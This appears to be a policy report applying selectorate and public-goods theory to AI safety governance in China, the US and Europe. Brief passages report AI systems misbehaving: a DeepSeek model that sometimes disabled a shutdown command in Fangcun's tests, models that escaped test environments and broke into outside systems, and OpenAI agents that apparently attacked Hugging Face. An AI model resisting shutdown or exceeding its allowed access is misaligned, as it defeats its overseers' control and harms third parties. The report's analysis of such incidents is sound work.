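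Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning if both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 percent. A state whose rival is pausing therefore compares

- pausing: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- racing: 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

If the rival pauses, the state prefers to pause when C is above about 1.59. If the rival races, pausing does much less good because the rival will probably win and take the same 15 percent risk. The total chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 percent, while the pausing state's chance of winning drops from 50 to 18 percent, so the state pauses only if C is at least 8.86. When C is between 1.59 and 8.86, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

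The other rows of the table come from putting different values into the same formulas.

| Situation | Lowest C at which the state pauses if its rival pauses | Lowest C at which it pauses if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Same, but with twice the technological uncertainty | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Evenly matched, loser gets 30 percent of the winner's benefit | 0.81 | 5.91 |
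| Leading state, with an 88 percent chance of winning | Any | 1.35 |
| Trailing state, with a 12 percent chance of winning | 3.56 | 16.38 |

The trailing state must fear catastrophe much more than the leading state does before it will pause. When C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it. A government may therefore refuse to slow down because it is behind, whatever the size of its coalition.

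Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In selectorate theory, the ruler's own payoffs are what matter. Suppose losing the race leaves her with what she has now, and winning raises the value of her future rule by a fraction a. Her loss from a catastrophe that ends her rule is then 1/a times her gain from winning, so C = 1/a. In the evenly matched case, she would join a mutual pause if she expected winning to add less than about 63 percent to the value of her future rule. She would pause while her rival kept racing only if she expected winning to add less than about 11 percent. Coalition size matters here only if it changes how much she expects to gain.

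If a ruler believes that losing the race would end her rule, a safe loss is as bad for her as a catastrophe. C is then zero, and she races unless she is well ahead and her rival has paused. Fear of losing power can therefore push a ruler towards a pause or a race, depending on whether she fears the technology or the rival more.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. Much of this evidence is American or British, and the polls measure American opinion, so it is weak evidence about the beliefs of a ruler who does not depend on voters. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists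 broadly agree that it is safe.

### Whether autonomous AI weakens authoritarian states

Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. He reasons that police can arrest or frighten a human opponent but cannot put an AI agent on trial or in prison, and that the threat of punishment does not motivate it. An agent also has no real loyalty to the nation or the Party, and it can move across borders and copy itself faster than any security service can follow. He adds that AI may leave many workers redundant and resentful in states whose governments justify their rule by economic growth.

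The first two points fit selectorate theory well, because the loyalty norm cannot keep an AI agent loyal if it has no private goods to lose. But a challenger can't bribe such an agent with private goods either, so a ruler might trust a well-controlled agent more than an ambitious general. Even if an operator cannot punish an agent, the operator can still shut it down or retrain it, unless it has escaped. Veitch's argument is therefore much stronger for loss of control than for the ordinary use of AI by police or officials.

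Veitch's point about workers is less certain. China got through its mass layoffs around 2000 partly by expanding welfare payments, and an economy that AI had made richer could afford more welfare spending. Veitch also thinks democracies would be unable to control autonomous AI. He argues that authoritarian rulers have a particular reason to fear it because they rely more on punishment, but he does not show that they could do anything about it.

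### What Chinese leaders have said

Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times, and told the authorities to pay close attention to its risks. Since their safety framework of September 2024, Chinese regulators had been describing a future AI that might replicate itself and seek power. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), a People's Daily article of 1 December on building a "safe and controllable" system of AI development, quotes Xi's call to strengthen awareness of risk.

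The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave a more detailed account on 13 September in a magazine that the internet regulator manages. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces his six risks:

- hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours;
- new models make cyberattacks easier and cheaper, and he named two American ones, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber;
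- foreign spies could collect more data, and Chinese users could leak it by using foreign AI products;
- countries with an advantage in AI could use technology controls and closed systems to hold others back;
- opaque algorithms and automated decisions could unsettle society faster than the law can adapt;
- AI is changing warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Most of the six involve people, many of them foreigners, using AI against China. None involves losing control of an advanced system. Chen wrote that hostile use of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", as translated in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). In Chinese official language, political security means above all the Party's hold on power.

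Chen's essay is good evidence that China's leaders see AI as a threat to the regime, which is part of the survival prediction. But the threat he puts first is opponents using cheap propaganda. Countering it means controlling information, which does little to stop an AI system from escaping or helping someone make a pathogen. Of his concerns, only cyberattacks on critical infrastructure overlap much with catastrophic risk. His emphasis may partly reflect his job, since his ministry deals with spies and subversion. Xi's statements suggest that the leadership's concerns are broader than the ministry's.

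The essay's remedies would mostly expand what the state can do. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险：系统影响政治安全环境*, Chen called for Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI safety, better warning of risks, more research on chips and basic AI theory, and faster construction of computing infrastructure. The supervision platform and warnings could help prevent a catastrophe, but the research and infrastructure would make Chinese AI more powerful, so the danger could still grow. In a passage translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen describes innovation as the primary driving force and security as "the baseline requirement".

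At almost the same time, Chinese officials dismissed American warnings about AI and rejected calls to slow its development (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, had called for a slower pace. The state-run Global Times called his proposal to contain China's AI an "unrealistic delusion", according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*.

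This is weak evidence that Beijing is indifferent to catastrophe. Amodei also wanted democracies to keep their lead over China and backed limits on exports of advanced chips, so accepting his plan would have meant staying behind. A trailing state in Roussel and colleagues' model would refuse it too. Donald Trump, who depends on a large coalition, also dismissed the warnings. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, reads Chen's essay as a signal that China will not trade data sovereignty and political security for an international safety agreement, according to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*. If he is right, Beijing would resist outside inspectors even if it shared the fears behind the inspections.

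Leaders give up little by making statements, but in China those statements can change what officials do, as Xi's backing for zero-COVID did. Unlike the sulphur dioxide targets, though, "human control" is not defined by a number, so a local official seeking promotion would find it hard to know how much control was enough. Funding for tests of dangerous capabilities, or a decision to delay a valuable system, would be better evidence that the survival motive was affecting policy. None of the statements by Xi or Chen commits China to such a delay.

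### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, describes how the channel could help if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Without it, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

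Both rulers have a selfish reason to want such a channel, because an accidental war could end their rule. A telephone line costs almost nothing and requires neither side to give up any capability, so agreeing to one is evidence of concern but not of restraint. Its value also depends on details, and the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement would define an incident and who would answer at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

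The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, 2026).

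That understanding rests on Bessent's description. VOA points out that the written statements released after the talks do not include it. The remarks by Xi that Rediff takes from the Chinese news agency Xinhua are about human control of AI in general, not its military use. Two years earlier, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

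The survival prediction should hold best for military command. A ruler who let machines decide when to use force would lose control of the organisation most able to overthrow him, and his generals would lose influence too. Xi would therefore have reason to keep humans in charge of the army even without an agreement. Trump would have the same reason despite his much larger coalition, so the understanding is weak evidence about whether coalition size matters.

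Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure in wartime could rely on the AI's recommendations. An officer might then formally approve every strike with only a few seconds to consider each one, and a foreign government would find it very hard to tell whether he had made the decision himself.

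## Coordination goods and AI safety built for political control

Xi Jinping's call to keep AI under human control leaves open which humans should control it. A government can inspect AI companies itself and keep the results secret. It can also let journalists, outside researchers and the companies' own employees discuss what they find. Openness exposes more dangers, but it also helps citizens criticise the government and organise against it. A ruler who depends on a small coalition may therefore pay for AI inspections and still forbid public discussion of them.

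### Goods that an autocrat can safely provide

In *Development and Democracy* (2005), Bueno de Mesquita and Downs asked why many autocracies grow richer without becoming democracies. Growth gives a ruler more tax revenue and more contented citizens, but it also produces educated people with the time and money for politics. Before those people can threaten him, they have to spread information, recruit members, choose leaders and settle on a plan. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs call the public goods that make this possible "coordination goods" and name four: political rights such as free speech, wider human rights such as freedom from arbitrary arrest, a free press, and broad access to higher education.

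Until the 1980s, many autocrats in Asia and Africa withheld all public goods, which damaged their economies. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs argue that governments such as China's later learnt to withhold only coordination goods and supply the rest. Fidel Castro risked nothing politically by improving health care in Cuba.

Cost does not explain why a ruler withholds coordination goods, because they are usually cheaper than roads or armies. A government that jams broadcasts and makes its own propaganda may even spend more suppressing a free press than it would allowing one. A ruler's failure to adopt a cheap AI safety measure, such as legal protection for engineers who report dangers, can therefore be stronger evidence of motive than failure to adopt an expensive one.

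Bueno de Mesquita and Downs examined about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999. Press freedom and civil liberties reduced an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 percent, for example from 90 percent to between 72 and 77 percent. Other public goods either made no difference to survival or improved it. Except at the highest incomes, an economy could keep growing while the government suppressed coordination goods, and regimes that combined growth with suppression were safer for at least five to ten years.

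These results appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, a magazine for general readers, without the statistical tables, so it is hard to judge how reliable they are. A government that is already losing power may allow a freer press, in which case its weakness explains both the freer press and its fall.

Later research on transparency has produced similar results and faces the same difficulty. In Princeton SPIA's *Q&A* about a book on information and political stability, the researchers report that transparency is associated with more stability in democracies but more mass uprisings in autocracies. They argue that people protest more readily when they realise that others share their view of the government. Transparency here means how much economic data a government reports to the World Bank. One analysis covering 1980 to 2010 linked a one-standard-deviation increase in transparency to a 40 to 50 percent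 higher risk that an autocracy would fall to a revolt or become a democracy, though some versions of the estimate were not statistically significant. Critics reply that the causation may run the other way, since a ruler who expects to fall anyway has less to lose by risking openness.

The same research found fewer coups in more transparent autocracies. A ruler who fears a coup more than mass protest may therefore have a reason to publish more information.

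Censorship also has drawbacks for the ruler. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that it hurts members of the winning coalition too, so the ruler has to give them more private goods. It also lowers economic output, so they expect it mainly from rulers who live on oil or foreign aid. China fits this poorly, because its government censors while taxing a productive economy. The 2005 article avoids this problem by assuming that coordination goods matter little for growth. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) note a drawback more directly related to safety. Restricting the media makes the bureaucracy less efficient. For example, officials can more easily hide a dangerous mine from their superiors when newspapers can't write about it.

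McGreevy-Stafford (2020) argues in a dissertation on Arab countries that dictators allow some opposition groups to publish and forbid others, depending on which choice will limit protest. A ruler might similarly tolerate technical debate about AI testing but silence anyone who asks which minister approved a model.

### Why "core public goods" means something else

Apart from peace, the "core public goods" in the founders' 2003 book are the same as, or very similar to, what Bueno de Mesquita and Downs called coordination goods in 2005. "Core" does not mean basic services, which this report calls standard public goods. Confusing the two would reverse the 2005 finding, because autocrats often supply basic services but withhold most of the core goods.

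The two accounts also differ in substance. In the 2003 theory, a small coalition reduces the supply of public goods in general, whereas in the 2005 article rulers have strong reasons to withhold only the goods that help their opponents. The 2005 version fits China's railways better, but it predicts less about a measure with no political effect, such as a secret test of whether a model can design a pathogen. Whether a ruler pays for such a measure depends on his revenue and on how much he fears the danger.

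### Sorting safety measures by who learns of a danger

Applying this to AI is inference. What matters for the ruler is who learns about a danger when a safety measure works.

| Measure | Who learns of a danger | Use to the ruler's opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Content rules for chatbots | Usually nobody | None, since the rules restrict them |
| Registration of models | The regulator | None |
| State monitoring and testing | The regulator and security services | None unless results leak |
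| Confidential incident reports | The regulator | Little |
| Public incident reports | Everyone | Evidence of official failure |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | A regulator, a court or the press | A safer way to accuse powerful people |
| Independent evaluators free to publish | Everyone | Credible critics outside the state |
| A critical press | Everyone | Help with nearly every kind of organising |

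The measures in the top half strengthen a ruler or leave him unaffected. Those in the bottom half help prevent accidents but expose him to political risk.

Fear of an AI catastrophe would not necessarily persuade the ruler to allow a free press. Suppose a regime-ending catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and a free press would halve that chance, making him one percentage point safer. By Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's estimate, the same free press would lower his yearly chance of survival by 13.5 to 18 points if it would otherwise be 90 percent. Unless he thinks a catastrophe much worse than a revolt, it is in his interest to keep the press closed even if he fully believes in the danger. Wanting to stay in power can therefore explain why a ruler would spend generously on AI testing but refuse to let outsiders see the results.

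Narrower measures would be far less risky for the ruler. Bad economic figures describe a hardship that millions of people already feel, so when the government publishes them, each citizen learns that others are angry too. A report that an AI agent escaped a test environment has no such effect unless the escape caused damage that people noticed or the government had hidden it.

### What China requires

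China's oldest rules on generative AI fit the prediction closely. Since August 2023, providers have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if their services have "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation", a criterion close to the definition of a coordination good. Output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the socialist system. The rules exempt organisations that develop a system without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company does not need to register an agent under them if it uses the agent only in its own laboratory.

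In 2024 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, told developers how to test for forbidden content. Developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. These rules protect the Party first, although they also cover discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets.

TC260's frameworks on AI safety cover many more dangers but are not binding. According to The Straits Times, the 2024 version warned about power-seeking AI, and the 2025 version added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, connected that principle to threats to human survival. TC260 published the third version under the regulator's guidance on 14 September 2026, according to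 *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) on Xinhua's website.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that people should watch for loss of control over its speed and direction. The next page calls AI innovation the top priority. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark.

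TC260's list of risks extends well beyond catastrophe. According to a commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews, it includes threats to ideological security, cognitive warfare and foreign export controls that cut off supplies. In the commentary's reading, Americans worry that technology will escape human control, while China worries that it will escape the order of state and society. The framework's length is therefore poor evidence of concern about catastrophe, but its provisions on agents are concrete. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human should approve risky operations, and operators should cancel an agent's credentials when they retire it.

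The framework also proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision and be exempted from liability under certain conditions. A regulator could grant this exemption to a favoured company and refuse it to a rival, so the exemption could become a private good.

In May 2026 the regulator and two other agencies issued guidelines on agents, asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. According to a longer version of the Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard, China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI said it would be the first in the world. If the standard includes tests of whether agents evade control, it will be better evidence for the survival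 prediction than any of the frameworks. The standard would protect users and computer networks, including those of people with no political influence.

In July 2026, new Chinese rules also took effect for services that imitate a human companion. The December 2025 draft repeated the usual bans on content that endangers national security, but it would also have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over when a user talks of suicide. Selectorate theory does not obviously predict these requirements, because they mostly protect lonely or vulnerable people, whose support the leadership does not need. But the government gives up little by imposing the rules, and a scandal over a child's suicide could anger many parents.

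### Where the information goes

In China, most safety information goes to officials or other companies. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published on China National Radio's website, 央广网, describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and regulators' spot checks. Tang Ning of a cybersecurity industry association says that industry bodies should pass incident notices to their clients and to security firms. Warnings shared this way are a club good. "Social supervision" is also an official part of the system, but none of the experts quoted explains how it would work.

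An official at a centre attached to the regulator admits in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. The theory expects a small-coalition ruler to tolerate this kind of safety work, so political fear probably didn't cause the gap. A shortage of qualified testers seems more likely.

An older case suggests that a Chinese company can be penalized for informing outsiders before the state. In November 2021 engineers at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, software used all over the world, and told the foundation that maintains it. Chinese media reported the next month that the industry ministry had suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry. Rules in force since that September require companies to report flaws in their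 products to the ministry within two days. Telling the foundation protected users in China and abroad, but the ministry's rule gave priority to informing the state.

Chinese companies disclose little about AI failures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that they are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). In October an investigative team with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division then acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" by some agents but said it had found no deliberate targeting. It attributed the activity to evaluations of other companies' models.

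That month, the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI published a more detailed report on DeepSeek's latest small model. Fangcun found the model safer than earlier ones, but when testers warned the model of a shutdown without telling it how to respond, it sometimes disabled the shutdown command and kept working. Fangcun's head, Xiaojian Li, said DeepSeek does far more safety work than it announces.

A Chinese company was able to publish this, which counts against a simple prediction that the government will suppress all independent evaluation. But Fangcun is one of only a few such testers in China, and it was assessing a private company rather than a ministry. Chan's explanation is also commercial. Chinese firms already struggle to win trust abroad, which would give them a reason to keep quiet under any government.

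Officials are less welcoming to foreign evaluators. Wang Lihong of the cyberspace regulator warned on 1 September that frontier models had escaped test environments and broken into outside systems. At the same press conference, she accused some countries of producing "misleading test reports" to discredit others' technology, Global Times reported in *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. She named no report, but Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Kimi K3 weeks earlier.

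### Disclosure in Europe and the United States

Rules in countries with larger coalitions also send much of the information to governments rather than the public.

| Law | Who receives incident reports | Time limit | What developers must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | A summary of the training data |
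| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Their safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A state AI office | 72 hours | Their safety framework |

California exempts individual incident reports from public-records requests and plans to publish only anonymised summaries. A small-coalition ruler could accept a similar confidential channel. Protection for people who speak out is a larger difference. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and the EU extended its whistleblower rules to the AI Act in August 2026. The EU's code also expects companies that sign it to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Illinois has a narrower disclosure duty, which requires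 employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, but it addresses unfair treatment rather than catastrophic risk.

American AI companies have withheld a lot of information from the public. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and the company told its staff but not the public. Until May 2024, it made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took weeks to publish a safety report on it.

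A company may also not know what its systems have done. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July, four days after the model repository Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

Companies in both countries therefore hide failures, and outsiders have to discover them. But in the United States, reporters exposed both the OpenAI hack and the agreements, and OpenAI dropped the agreements within days. Those reporters needed a free press and sources who were not afraid of prison, which the country had long before anyone worried about AI. The comparison therefore does not show that voters demanded AI transparency. A large coalition may help with AI safety mainly because it makes coordination goods, such as a free press, available for every purpose.

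### Whether tools of control also prevent accidents

A defender of the Chinese approach could reply that political control and accident prevention use the same tools. A regulator that knows which services exist and can order companies to withdraw them has much of what a safety agency needs. Chinese companies do respond to regulation. According to *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (South China Morning Post, July 2026), two of the largest were withdrawing products as the rules on human-like services approached. The same kind of test can check whether a chatbot refuses political questions and whether it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Agent identities that help the police trace a dissident's bot would also help an engineer find an escaped agent.

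This argument is right about misuse of public chatbots but weaker for loss of control, because the registration rules depend on a service's influence over the public, and a dangerous system might have no public users. Many Chinese developers also let anyone download their models, and a filter on a company's website does nothing once someone runs the model elsewhere. American security firms say that testers could trick Kimi models into giving recipes for biological weapons.

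When only the state supervises AI, safety also depends on officials acting on bad news, and Soviet officials failed to act on warnings about Chernobyl's control rods. A regulator who approved a model has a reason to play down evidence that the approval was a mistake.

Confidential reporting could also remedy this. Since 1976, American pilots have reported mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA, which removes names before publishing the reports. Pilots who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, and they trust the system partly because NASA does not enforce aviation rules. A Chinese equivalent for AI would need to be independent of both the ministry that promotes the industry and the regulator that approves AI models. It would threaten the leadership far less than a free press and cost very little.

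## Why governments with large coalitions may underprovide global safety

Elections and a free press make a government answer to its own citizens, but not to foreigners. An American president who needs about 75 million votes has good reason to protect Americans from a dangerous AI system, but the people she also protects in Nigeria or Indonesia cannot vote for her. Even a very large winning coalition contains only a small fraction of the people an AI catastrophe could kill.

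### What one country would pay alone

Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, describes the free-rider problem with a simple model. Each of n countries chooses how much to contribute to a good that all of them enjoy. The payoff to a country that contributes x is

a·X − (k + x)²/2

Here X is the sum of all contributions, a is the value of one unit of the good to this country, and a higher k makes contributing more expensive. When the country contributes x, one more unit costs it k + x. If its government considers only its own people, it contributes until that cost reaches a, so it chooses x = a − k. If the countries decided together, they would count the benefit to all n of them, and each would contribute n·a − k.

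Suppose the world consists of 25 identical countries, each with 4 percent of the population, and set a to 1 and k to 0. Each country contributes 1 unit if they all act alone and 25 if they all cooperate, so free-riding leaves the world with 4 percent of the best amount. It also reduces each country's payoff from 312.5 to 24.5. A ruler with a small coalition would contribute even less if he ignored the benefit to most of his own citizens.

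The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. For some dangers, a country of that size can still be a privileged group in Olson's sense, because its own losses are enough to justify the spending. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, and that the victims would be spread evenly over the world. Suppose also that the government values each life at $10 million, somewhat less than American agencies do. Simple arithmetic then gives these values:

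| Who would die | Value of the safeguard to the whole world | Value to Americans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $8.2 trillion | $340 billion |
| 1 percent of the world's population | $82 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 1 million people | $1 billion | $41 million |

If the safeguard costs $20 billion and the catastrophe would kill everyone, Americans get back 17 times what they spend, even if they place no value on foreign lives. If the catastrophe would kill 1 percent of the world, the world still gets back four times the cost, but Americans get back only 17 cents on the dollar. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued similarly in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis of American interests would justify much more spending to prevent global catastrophes.

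Free-riding still reduces total spending on safety. A self-interested American government stops spending when its last dollar buys a dollar's worth of protection for Americans, but the world would benefit most if it continued until that dollar bought Americans only about 4 cents' worth. This arithmetic applies better to safeguards than to a pause in development.

No government spends anywhere near this much on AI safety, probably in part because leaders doubt the danger. But even when a danger is global, free-riding cannot explain why a country forgoes an investment that would pay for itself at home. Domestic politics is probably part of the explanation.

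### Why agreements stay small

Countries could agree to contribute more, but in Harstad's model a voluntary agreement keeps at most three members. Members consider how their contributions benefit one another, so in the example each member of a group of three contributes 3 units. If one leaves, it returns to contributing 1, and the other two cut their contributions to 2 each. The country that leaves saves 4 in costs and loses 4 units of the public good, so it breaks even. In a group of four, a country that left would save 7.5 and lose only 6.

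Harstad notes that many real treaties are much larger than this limit, and that the limit changes under other assumptions about costs. The result is also less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because only a few countries have companies that can train the most advanced models. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of those companies.

Even a two-country agreement needs support at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiators as playing a "two-level game", against foreign governments and their own legislatures at once. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Harstad says such checks favour the status quo, so they protect a good treaty from sudden repeal but also make it harder to conclude one.

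### Voters and prevention

The best-known evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the counties' votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, yet the government spent more than ten times as much on relief as on preparedness.

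Voters reward disaster relief in other countries too. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that after the Elbe flooded in 2002, the German government's relief effort raised the main governing party's vote share by about 7 percentage points in the affected areas. About a quarter of the gain lasted until the 2005 election.

Other researchers dispute what this implies. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued in 2019 that voters may fail to reward prevention even if they aren't short-sighted. Voters often can't tell whether a project is necessary or a gift to the politician's friends, so a sensible voter might distrust it. Quiroz Flores and Smith concluded that leaders with large coalitions have more reason to prepare, because deaths can cost them their jobs. Smirnov and colleagues found this argument more convincing than Healy and Malhotra's.

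Both findings could be right, since voters can see both a relief cheque and a high death toll. Experience with disasters also seems to matter. Smirnov and colleagues cite work by Eric Neumayer and others showing that countries prone to strong storms and earthquakes suffer less economic damage from them, presumably because they prepare for them.

Applied to AI, this suggests that elected leaders, like rulers who fear unrest, will underinvest in safety until something goes visibly wrong. Responding afterward can work for accidents that a country survives, but a catastrophe that kills everyone would leave nobody to learn from it and no voters to punish the government.

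### Leaders who will leave office

Elected leaders also pay for protection that may be useful only after they have gone. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, model this with two parties that alternate in power. A dollar is worth more to a party while it controls the budget, so each government prefers to leave costly action to its successors. The strength of this preference depends on

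β = 1 − (1 − p)·Δ/b

where p is the chance that the party will be in power in the future, Δ is the extra value of a dollar to the party in office, and b measures the benefit of polluting. A government with β equal to 1 treats its successors' choices as its own. With p at 0.5 and Δ at half of b, β is 0.75, and the government would like its successors to cut pollution by a third more than they will choose to.

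A treaty lets a government commit its successors, so more countries may want to join one. The largest stable membership is

m ≤ 2 + √[1 + (1 − β²)/(ε/γ)²]

where γ is the harm that a unit of a country's pollution does at home and ε is the harm it does in each other country. If ε is a tenth of γ, a β of 0.75 raises the limit from three members to eight. But if the pollution harms every country equally, the limit stays at three whatever the value of β.

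This makes treaties a better remedy for some AI dangers than for others. An accident that mainly damages the country where it happens resembles the first case, and a government worried about its successors might welcome a treaty requiring inspections. A system that could kill everyone resembles the second. The model also assumes that a treaty binds later governments, but the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice.

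Small-coalition rulers may have a better incentive here because they usually expect to stay in office longer. But Harstad and Kessler also interpret Δ as a measure of corruption, and a corrupt ruler who could lose power suddenly has reason to take what he can now.

Rotation in office could also help explain why democracies sign more treaties. Harstad describes incumbents who deliberately sign weak treaties to give voters a reason to re-elect them, since the incumbents would honour the treaties but their opponents might not. That would fit Bättig and Bernauer's finding that democracies promised more on climate than they delivered.

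### Lobbying and election money

Safety rules impose large costs on a few companies and spread their benefits over millions of people, each of whom has little reason to organise. Olson argued that the small group tends to get its way in such cases. Selectorate theory doesn't explain this easily, because it treats policy as the leader's way of rewarding voters and leaves out companies that pay politicians.

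AI companies have rapidly expanded their lobbying in Washington. Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million between July and September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told reporters that all the money was spent opposing regulation.

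Campaign spending in the November 2026 midterm elections contradicts him. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future, a network backed by the investor Marc Andreessen that wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has money from Anthropic and Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, but many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats.

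Money did not settle every race. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, but he lost his primary in June. In the general election, AI and cryptocurrency groups had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

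Organised companies are better placed to block laws than to pass them. A bill must pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then survive a possible veto, so an opponent needs to succeed at only one of these stages. The AI industry has found it harder to pass its own laws. In July 2025, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

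### American policy in 2026

The federal government relied on voluntary measures throughout 2026. In June Donald Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine the most advanced AI models before release. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment and have an internal team check that the controls work. They also agreed to hire an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results.

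Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also does not specify what the auditors must test or who they will be. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials on 4 October to coordinate policy and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days.

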